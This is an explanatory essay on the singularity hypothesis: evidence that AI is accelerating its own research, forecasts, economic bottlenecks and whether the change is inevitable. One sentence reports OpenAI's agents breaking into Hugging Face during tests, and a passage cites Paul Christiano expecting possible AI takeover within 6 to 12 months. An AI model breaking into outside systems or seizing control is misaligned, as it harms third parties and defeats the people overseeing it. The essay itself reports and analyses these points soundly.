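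This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. The speedup is still far from an intelligence explosion, and the evidence covers only about a year, so it can't show whether the speedup will grow from twofold to fourfold or stay near twofold. A rise would be more informative than the present figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

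### The case that real work shows no explosion

The technologist Ramez Naam sees little sign of an intelligence explosion in the same period. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The previous section's rough figure of 0.6 for the software loop implies that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. The size of the disagreement shows how much these estimates depend on the models behind them. Naam adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

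Naam's later argument, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, relies more on data. He compares benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own work. From June to October 2026, the length of the internal tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's trend. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks with results a machine can score, while real research is messier.

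Naam's data and METR's mostly come from different companies. METR inspected only Anthropic, while Naam uses little from Anthropic because it hasn't published comparable detail. Naam and METR also measure different things, so both could be right if AI is improving twice as fast at well-defined problems but slowly at the messy parts of research. The messy parts matter more to the singularity hypothesis in the long run because they are the likely bottleneck.

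Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving famous problems within a few years. He argues that both fields reward persistence and the ability to exploit many easy improvements. The rejected papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that persistence is not yet enough.

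Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute soon. Participants at their workshop in July 2025 had four different pictures of automation in mind:

- **Explosion.** AI does more and more of the research, and each gain in speed helps to remove the next obstacle.
- **Fizzle.** AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too meagre to keep improving it.
- **Fixed bottleneck.** Some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest.
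- **Expanding work.** Whenever AI takes over a task, people find that progress requires a new kind of contribution from them.

Claude's rise to leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's research fits all four, as would a rise to 50 per cent. Someone who expects an explosion can blame a weak result on the software tools around a model, and a sceptic can say a strong one came from AI doing the easy tasks first. A better test would be whether AI starts succeeding on the upper rungs of the ladder, and whether people at AI companies keep finding new work that only they can do.

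### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, though 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Fifteen researchers distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

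Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff said academics hadn't watched the progress from inside. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave universities for companies. Each group may know something the other doesn't, and each has reasons to favour its own view.

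The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view, because the sample was not random and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

In larger surveys, researchers predict that human-level AI will arrive much later than many people at AI companies expect. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2060.

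The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050. To meet the survey's definition, AI would have to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate AI research long before then, so this forecast doesn't rule out an earlier intelligence explosion. The institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

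### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of AI's effect on research have sometimes been too low. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that, although the bottom of METR's range just reaches his forecast.

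*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI research becomes automated within a few years, has had a mixed record. thezvi writes that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, but Naam finds that AI at OpenAI is falling behind it on real tasks. Whether such a forecast counts as successful depends partly on which measure people choose afterwards.

The AI Futures Project has revised its scenario's dates as data came in. In early 2026, it reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, describes another round of revisions prompted by METR's report in November. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress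 soon and thinks AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half and warns that others are overreacting.

Such large revisions after one report suggest that the earlier forecasts rested on little data. The report concerns one company, and most of its best evidence remains secret. It gives good reason to take an early date more seriously, but not to expect one.

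In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, which is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Claude has not met that standard in AI research. Summarizing METR's findings in November, McCandlish said that AI still couldn't on its own make the most important contributions to training a model.

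One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues proposed a 40-hour time horizon as a milestone that is easier to check. He thought reaching it might take another five doublings. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.5 to 4 months, as it has recently, AI would reach 40 hours in the first half of 2027. METR will need longer tasks to tell whether it has.

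## Whether fast AI progress means fast change in society

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that estimate describes work inside one company. Even if the speed-up grew into an intelligence explosion, it would first produce better models and more copies of them. Hospitals, factories and governments would change only after someone had turned the models into useful products and other people had reorganised their work around them. Two accounts from 2025 disagree about how long that would take.

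### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They measure AI research effort, the total research work done by AI systems, by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. It grows when models become more capable or cheaper to run, and when companies buy more chips to run them. Based on trends in early 2025, they estimate that it grows at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.

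Even if AI's contribution to research grows fast, it will make little difference at first because it starts small. Progress would speed up once AI did as much research as people. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point by about 2045, and possibly much sooner. The table gives their two scenarios for the ten years after that.

| Yearly growth | Trend in early 2025 | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
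|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5-fold | None | 2-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | At least 25-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort, total rise in ten years | | About ten-million-fold | About a hundred-trillion-fold |

One passage of the paper gives ten-billion-fold for the conservative scenario, but growth of 5-fold a year comes to about ten million.

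They use the Jones model to work out how much research effort a century of progress in a decade would need. A now stands for the technology of the whole economy, λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4. When the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology's growth rate settles at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent. To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. It must then rise by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, because ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast. Ten years at 40 per cent is a 29-fold rise, so the total increase in research effort is 21.5 × 29, or a little over 600-fold.

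The conservative scenario exceeds this by a factor of more than 10,000. But much of that margin depends on extra researchers remaining useful however many there are. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a formula in which each tenfold increase in the workforce adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase then makes technology grow only about 13 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is then no longer clear.

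Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. To allow for this, the formula gives thinking a weight of 70 per cent in research and everything physical 30 per cent, roughly the split between labour and other costs in research spending. In this formula, more thinking can always make up for missing equipment, so ten million times as much thinking in the same laboratories would still raise research effort about 80,000-fold. But more thinking can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years.

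MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some fields to lag. Progress would be fastest where researchers can do much of the work by reasoning and simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower in particle physics and drug development. They argue that the average could still reach a century's worth of progress even if medicine made none. But they also note that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes much more productive, as happened with farming, which now accounts for less than 1 per cent of US output. A huge advance in mathematics might therefore change daily life less than a modest one in medicine.

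Turning ideas into machines depends on robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to design them and to direct the people who build the first ones, so industrial growth would start gradually. Later, robots could build factories that make more robots, extending the chip-production loop described earlier to all of industry. If an automated factory could build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of such factories worked on making more factories, their number would double about every two and a half years.

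Their estimate for robots is faster. A robot that works around the clock might do the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, it would pay for itself in less than six months. This holds only while robots are scarce, because having many of them would lower the price of the work they do. The paper also compares the dexterity of current general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

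MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that people and institutions might not keep up with faster technological progress. They compare it to living through a century of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. They see the lag mainly as a danger, because people would have to make hard decisions with too little time to think.

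### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the same slowness limits how fast AI can change the world. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of a method from its application in products and its diffusion through society. It divides diffusion into early use by individuals and the later adaptation of organisations and laws. In a talk of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan's examples are large language models for invention, an AI code editor for application, and individuals using AI to create simple apps for early use.

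Each step from developing AI to adopting it widely limits how fast society can change. According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades, not months, to transform most fields, even if language models keep improving quickly. Hospitals have tried using AI to predict conditions such as sepsis, but it has often failed in practice. Self-driving cars took far longer than their developers expected because driving involves so many unusual situations.

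In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, many of them unpredictable. They are replying to critics, who have often read "normal" as "minor". The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the idea of AI as normal technology is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI brings its benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so individuals, firms and governments have many chances to shape what happens.

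This makes their view hard to test by watching AI models. They write that people shouldn't become more sympathetic to it when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic after a breakthrough. The evidence that matters is how people use AI. They object to the popular statistic that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, because it counts everyone who tried the product, whether or not they changed the way they work. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day.

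That example also shows how quickly a barrier can disappear. When GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, the use of reasoning models rose dramatically. OpenAI could remove this barrier because it was a menu in the company's own product. A software update can't remove medical liability rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

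Another criticism, from Scott Alexander, is that they say too little about recursive self-improvement. They answer that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because AI can't overcome external obstacles by improving its own design. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The speed-up at Anthropic doesn't meet that condition, though it makes the footnote more important than it was in 2025.

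They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against the giver's interests, so this doesn't refute the prediction as worded. It does weaken the reasoning behind it, which was that people are already close to the limit in such tasks.

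The claim that risks arise at deployment has held up less well. During OpenAI's own tests, its agents broke into Hugging Face before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could count running an agent as deploying it, but then very little time separates development from deployment. Slow diffusion protects society from disruptions that require many users, such as mass unemployment, but much less from harm that a single user or a single company's agents can cause.

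### When a bottleneck holds

Suppose a company needs 100 days to release a product. AI makes 90 per cent of the process 100 times faster, so those 90 days shrink to 0.9. The remaining 10 days, in which customers test the product, don't change. The whole process now takes 10.9 days, about nine times faster than before. Making the automated part another 100 times faster would save less than a day, whereas halving the testing time would cut the total to 5.9 days.

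Testing used to take a tenth of the time and now takes more than nine-tenths, so the company has a much stronger reason to shorten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect researchers to respond to bottlenecks by designing better experiments, running more of them at once, reusing old data and replacing some experiments with simulations. Spending more money also helps if a company can buy more of the scarce input.

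These methods fail when steps must happen in order, when several parties must agree, or when the purpose of a step is to let time pass. A simulation may suggest that a drug is safe, but doctors still have to wait to see whether side effects appear after two years. During the Covid-19 pandemic, US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice may partly explain the delay. More research would not have shortened the notice period, but a change in the law could have.

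Removing a bottleneck in one firm may also do little for society. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition can absorb the gains in law and scientific research. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce documents ten times faster, each may have to read ten times as many.

Whether a century of technological progress could change society within a decade depends partly on whether slow adoption delays inventions or limits how many can spread at once. If each invention takes 15 years to spread but any number can spread at once, a century's worth still reaches society over a single decade, but 15 years later. If courts, regulators and managers can handle only so many changes at a time, inventions queue up and change stays gradual. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a delay of a few years. But they measure technology by economy-wide productivity, which rises only when people put ideas to use, so their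 calculation also assumes that society could absorb ten times as much change each year.

### Firms, software and jobs in 2026

The share of US firms using AI rose steadily from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on answers to the same question in the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026; Alex Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). At that pace, half of US firms would use AI in a little under five years. The survey counts a firm that uses AI occasionally the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it, so the figure is weak evidence of how deeply AI is changing firms.

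McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating earnings stayed at 37 per cent. Firms reported these effects themselves, and McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, has no obvious reason to understate them.

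Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed software from the writing of code to its use. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent (MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Downloads did not rise as much as releases. The gap between coding and releases is about what the bottleneck arithmetic predicts if writing code makes up a little over a third of the work behind a release and the rest gets no faster. The gap between releases and downloads suggests that users' attention is a bottleneck too. This is some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because AI is strong in software and regulation there is light.

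Effects on jobs are visible mainly among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers. This kind of comparison can't fully separate AI from other causes, such as overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic. If AI is the cause, it may be affecting people's careers before it affects total employment, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

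Economists also read the productivity figures differently. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University sees a "productivity revival" and has found a small group of users whose AI agents finish weeks of work in hours. In the same article, Stephen Brown of Capital Economics notes that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. Yet for the US economy as a whole, The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives an estimate of about 1.9 per cent productivity growth in 2025, just below the long-run average of 2 per cent. It also cites the economist Jason Furman's estimate that spending on data centres and related equipment produced roughly 90 per cent of US growth in the first half of that year. Such spending adds to output even if the data centres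 make nobody more productive.

Weak productivity growth is an old problem for forecasts of accelerating change. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes Kurzweil admitting in 2024 that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, though his theory would suggest the opposite.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) looks for signs that such growth is about to begin. He considers an economy in which machines can replace workers so well that it can grow just by adding machines. A growing share of income would then go to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings and software. He sets the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20 per cent a year. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital receives about 80 per cent of all income.

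He derived six tests from this model and concluded that the singularity was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of the tests every month, along with other measures. The table compares its ratings of 1 July 2026 with the results in an earlier version of Nordhaus's paper, which used data up to about 2015.

| Sign of a coming singularity | Nordhaus, data to about 2015 | Stanford, July 2026 |
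|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Weakly positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Computers and software make up more of all capital | Weakly positive | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
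| Official figures miss a growing amount of productivity | Negative | Not tracked |

Even the two positive results implied a distant date. Nordhaus extended the trend in capital's share of income and found that it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take twenty years.

In July, two of the twelve indicators in Stanford's tracker gave strong evidence of transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab compares each indicator with the range it would expect if the trend had gone flat after 2010, so an old trend can count as strong evidence just by continuing. Capital's share of income is an example. Haver Analytics reports that labour's share of US income fell from 69 to 61 per cent between 2000 and 2022, mostly before generative AI existed, and that the further fall many people expect from AI hasn't happened yet.

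In July, the tracker still rated growth in output and productivity, which would show a transformation most directly, as neutral. It rated real interest rates as mild evidence of a transformation, up from neutral in an earlier edition. Real interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, but they can rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing. In that earlier edition, the economist Phil Trammell of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in the data.

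Newer models give some reason not to rely too heavily on Nordhaus's first test. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which using machines produces data that makes them more productive. In the model, data and capital can cause runaway growth only in combination, with output reaching infinity at a finite date. Workers and machines may complement each other at first, but better data eventually lets machines replace workers task by task, so labour could look hard to replace until fairly late.

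Investment is a more forward-looking measure than past growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate the growth that would justify what companies are spending on AI. Their estimate for long-run growth is about 7 per cent a year on average, with a great deal of risk. At that rate the economy would double every ten years or so, which is much faster than today but well short of Nordhaus's 20 per cent. The estimate assumes that companies are investing sensibly, and it would be much less informative if they are overspending to compete with their rivals.

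None of these measures would give much warning of an intelligence explosion. AI research employs few people and produces a small part of national output, and statistical agencies take months to publish their figures. Progress inside a frontier developer could become many times faster while the productivity figures still looked normal.

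## Whether the change is inevitable or chosen

Because official statistics would give little warning of an intelligence explosion, people would have to decide whether to allow one before they could see its effects on the economy. Some supporters of the singularity hypothesis think people have no such choice because the change is inevitable. Critics reply that companies, investors and governments are choosing to bring it about and could choose something else. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "inevitable" has at least three meanings.

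### Three meanings of "inevitable"

- **Unpreventable.** Nobody could stop the change, whatever they did. A solar eclipse is inevitable in this sense.
- **Conditional.** The change will come if people keep developing the technology, but they could stop. A town that pumps water out of the ground faster than rain replaces it will run dry unless it pumps less.
- **Competitive.** People could prevent the change by acting together, but each has a reason to go ahead because a rival might. Fishing crews can empty a lake this way, even if every crew would prefer that they all caught less.

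These claims need different evidence. The claim that the change can't be prevented is false if a worldwide agreement to stop could work, even if nobody ever signs one. The conditional claim could still be true after such an agreement, because it is only about what happens without one. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence is conditional, since it allows that people might be able to build the machine but not want to. The competitive claim is a forecast of how rivals will behave, so whether it is true can change from one decade to the next.

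Even if human-level AI is certain to arrive eventually, it may not be certain to arrive by 2030, or to replace workers instead of helping them. The singularity hypothesis forecasts a sudden change, so anyone who calls that change inevitable has to show that nobody can slow it down, not just that AI will keep improving.

### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil's claim that the singularity is inevitable rests on his law of accelerating returns. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his answer to the objection that every technology eventually stops improving. He accepts that each one follows an S-curve, with growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then plateaus. But he thinks each technology builds on earlier ones, and that successive, ever steeper S-curves add up to exponential growth. He traces the pattern back through human tools and the first brains to the chemical structures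 that formed after the Big Bang, and he has called the singularity humanity's "destiny".

The recent part of this trend reflects what people did while they wanted more computing power and were willing to pay for it. The law describing the trend doesn't require them to continue, though a trend this old may seem too large for any government to stop. World population growth also accelerated until people began having smaller families.

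The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for exponential growth. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when growth will level off. Modis's method has also failed. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent of people, but in the United States it is now about 92 per cent. Both kinds of curve can fit past data, but forecasters can't use them to predict what people will decide to fund next.

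### Competition and simultaneous invention

Vinge called the singularity inevitable in 1983, according to Fisher and Severini, and ten years later he argued that competition would keep people working towards it. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He concluded that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

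He thought the same pressure would undermine safety rules built into the machines. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

This argument is about competition, and it is a strong one against a ban in a single country. Vinge presents it as if no ban could work, but a ban joined by every country able to build the machine would fail only if one of them cheated or left. He doesn't discuss whether the others could detect this.

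Another argument for inevitability is that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. *Progression of the Inevitable* describes how the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched scientists' letters and notebooks for such cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five people credited with the "exclusive" discovery of the steamboat. Kelly (2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton later combined their list with others and reached 1,546 cases. Kelly takes these cases as evidence that inventors are almost interchangeable.

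The cases suggest that one inventor's refusal would often have made little difference, but they don't show that a whole society couldn't refuse. Hall and Héroult both worked in countries where a cheap way to make aluminium was valuable, and neither government tried to stop them. The lists also leave out inventions that nobody made, so they can't show what share of possible inventions people eventually make.

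### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom proposed a more general claim in 2009, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases.

The exception applies only if technological development in general ends, so the conjecture implies that a permanent ban on one important technology would eventually fail if other research continued. But the conjecture allows delays of any length, which makes it compatible with a good deal of choice about AI. Bostrom has also argued that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them.

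### Mechanize's argument

A much stronger recent version comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed roughly which technologies people will develop and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor.

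Besides simultaneous inventions, Barnett and colleagues point to civilisations that developed separately. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, yet both had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, money, tax officials and professional armies. For AI, they use the chip company Nvidia's revenue to infer that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

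They accept that governments have restrained nuclear power and human cloning. But nuclear power has substitutes such as coal and gas, and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think the real test is a technology that brings a large, quick advantage nothing else can provide. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to limit them.

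Barnett and colleagues expect AI that replaces workers to pass this test more easily than AI that assists them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that AIs able to replace people will "likely" be far more competitive in the long run, "making their creation inevitable", but a premise that is only likely doesn't show that the result is inevitable.

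### The case for choice

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier denies that technology creates itself. His argument is partly political, since he thinks believing in human agency supports an economy in which people earn their own way and direct their own lives. This is a reason to want people in control, but it doesn't show that they are. Better evidence is that people still supervise the research AI does at companies such as Anthropic. Lanier's point would weaken if AI took over the supervision too, so people have the most control before that happens.

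The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote a 1977 book on the idea of autonomous technology, and Dotson (2015) credits him with the first analysis of the idea's political implications. In a later essay, Winner described a tomato-harvesting machine that University of California researchers developed. It was so expensive that it suited only large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. In Winner's view, researchers and large growers had kept supporting each other's work, without anyone plotting against small farms. People had chosen this change, but most of those who lost by it had no say in the choice.

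Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who developed an approach called the social construction of technology, made a similar point about early bicycles. Young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle for being fast and daring, but other riders found it dangerous. The design that became standard depended partly on whose problems engineers tried to solve. The air-filled tyre began as a way to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists jeered at it until riders who used it began to win. Although people disagreed about what a bicycle was for, racing settled whether the tyre was worth using.

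In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that companies can develop technology to replace workers or to give them new and more productive tasks, and that the choice depends on who has power and what those people think technology is for. During the first decades of Britain's industrial revolution, output grew much faster than workers' wages. Workers gained a larger share later, when new industries created work for them and they had more political power. On this view, full automation is one possible direction for AI, and laws, taxes and public research funding can make others more attractive.

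In *Technocalvinism*, Drago gives renewable energy as an example of a change in direction. Solar and wind power once cost too much to compete with coal, but governments subsidised them and engineers improved them until they could. The example fits Barnett and colleagues' rule about substitutes better than Drago suggests, since people could move away from coal only when they had something to replace it. But it also shows that people can develop a substitute on purpose.

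Drago also disputes the comparison with the Aztecs, who knew about wheels and put them on toys but didn't build carts or wheelbarrows. *No True Scotland*, a critical essay on the same subject, adds that the comparison becomes circular if a society counts as a civilisation only when it has things such as monuments, roads and an army. However, the Aztecs' neighbours had no carts either, so no rival could gain an advantage from them. The example shows that people can ignore a useful technology when doing so doesn't put them at a competitive disadvantage.

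Their two-year gap between sufficient computing power and GPT-4 might instead reflect how many people were trying, rather than how little their efforts mattered. Drago thinks AI arrived early because of particular decisions. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and donors who expected no financial return funded OpenAI at the start.

His most serious objection is that the claim is hard to test. If people give up a technology, the claim's defenders can say that the technology never offered a decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues could answer this by naming technologies that do offer one, and doing so before anyone knows whether governments will manage to restrain them.

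### Talk of inevitability

Beliefs about inevitability can also affect what happens. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses this example to argue that forecasts about AI can change its effects on society. Fisher and Severini apply the same reasoning to the race to build human-level AI. They argue that companies and states that believe it is certain to come have a strong reason to get it first, and that if it does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

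The belief that the change is inevitable can suit the companies that build AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published in September and October 2024. Altman describes a path from the Stone Age to an "Intelligence Age" and sums up years of research in the words "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that this leaves out the investments and disputed technical decisions that made it work. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or duties to investors, so the companies appear as necessary guides to the future rather than as businesses.

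Barkett overstates how far both men treat the future as settled. In one central passage, Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". The study covers only two texts and has no evidence of how readers responded to them. Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressures might explain some of the resemblance between the texts.

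Critics of the companies sometimes write the same way. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find determinism in three texts: one by people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, one by people who want to speed up its development, and one by people who campaign against its present harms. They also cite a study finding that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable.

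But their definition of determinism is broad. They count the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as determinist because it expects a catastrophe unless governments halt the development of superintelligence. That forecast is conditional, and the institute would have no reason to call for a halt if it thought nobody could stop AI.

These studies show how the belief spreads and who might benefit from it, but not whether it is true. Altman could benefit from people thinking AI is inevitable and still be right that it is.

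### What each side concedes

Both sides concede that people may have some influence over the change. Vinge writes that people start the process, as a small disturbance can start an avalanche. They can therefore influence its initial conditions and make some bad outcomes less likely, although they may not know which actions would help. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They also want full automation to come sooner, partly because earlier medical cures could extend billions of lives, so they agree that timing matters. A thirty-year delay could make a sudden change gradual.

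On the other side, Drago accepts that most inventions depend on earlier ones, and that changing the direction of technology takes money, talent and sustained effort. Jedlička thinks physical and energy limits will almost certainly constrain future AI, whatever society wants. Fisher and Severini say that the case for a transformation by AI is hard but possible to make, and easier for someone who claims only that it is likely.

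Writers still disagree about whether rivals can hold back together, and for how long. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit accepts that humanity is not well coordinated at present but objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility of improvement. They can reply that AI companies may not wait for it.

### Dafoe's middle position

The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, compares technology to an open door. An invention makes something possible, and people decide whether to use it. The comparison leaves out what happens to those who decline to use an invention when a rival adopts it first.

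In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that either view can be right, depending above all on the scale at which people look. A historian who studies one invention over a few years will find groups arguing about designs and making real choices. Over centuries and across many societies, military and economic competition affects which of those choices survive. If a society rejects a technology that makes its rivals richer or better armed, those rivals may conquer it, outgrow it or lead it to copy them. Dafoe calls this mechanism military-economic adaptationism.

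Suppose ten countries with economies of equal size each decide whether to adopt a new technology. Two adopt it and grow by 5 per cent a year, while the other eight grow by 2 per cent. After fifty years, the adopters' share of total output has risen from a fifth to just over half, although no country has changed its decision. If the technology had raised growth only to 2.2 per cent, their share would still be below 22 per cent.

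Competition therefore leaves less room for choice when a technology gives a large advantage, when its users can turn it against others, and when nobody protects those who decline it. With AI, the room for choice depends partly on how fast it changes the economy. If bottlenecks keep growth close to normal, a country could hold back for years without much disadvantage. If AI brought an economic explosion, a country that held back alone would soon be much weaker than its rivals. The pressure to take part would therefore be stronger the closer growth came to what the singularity hypothesis predicts.

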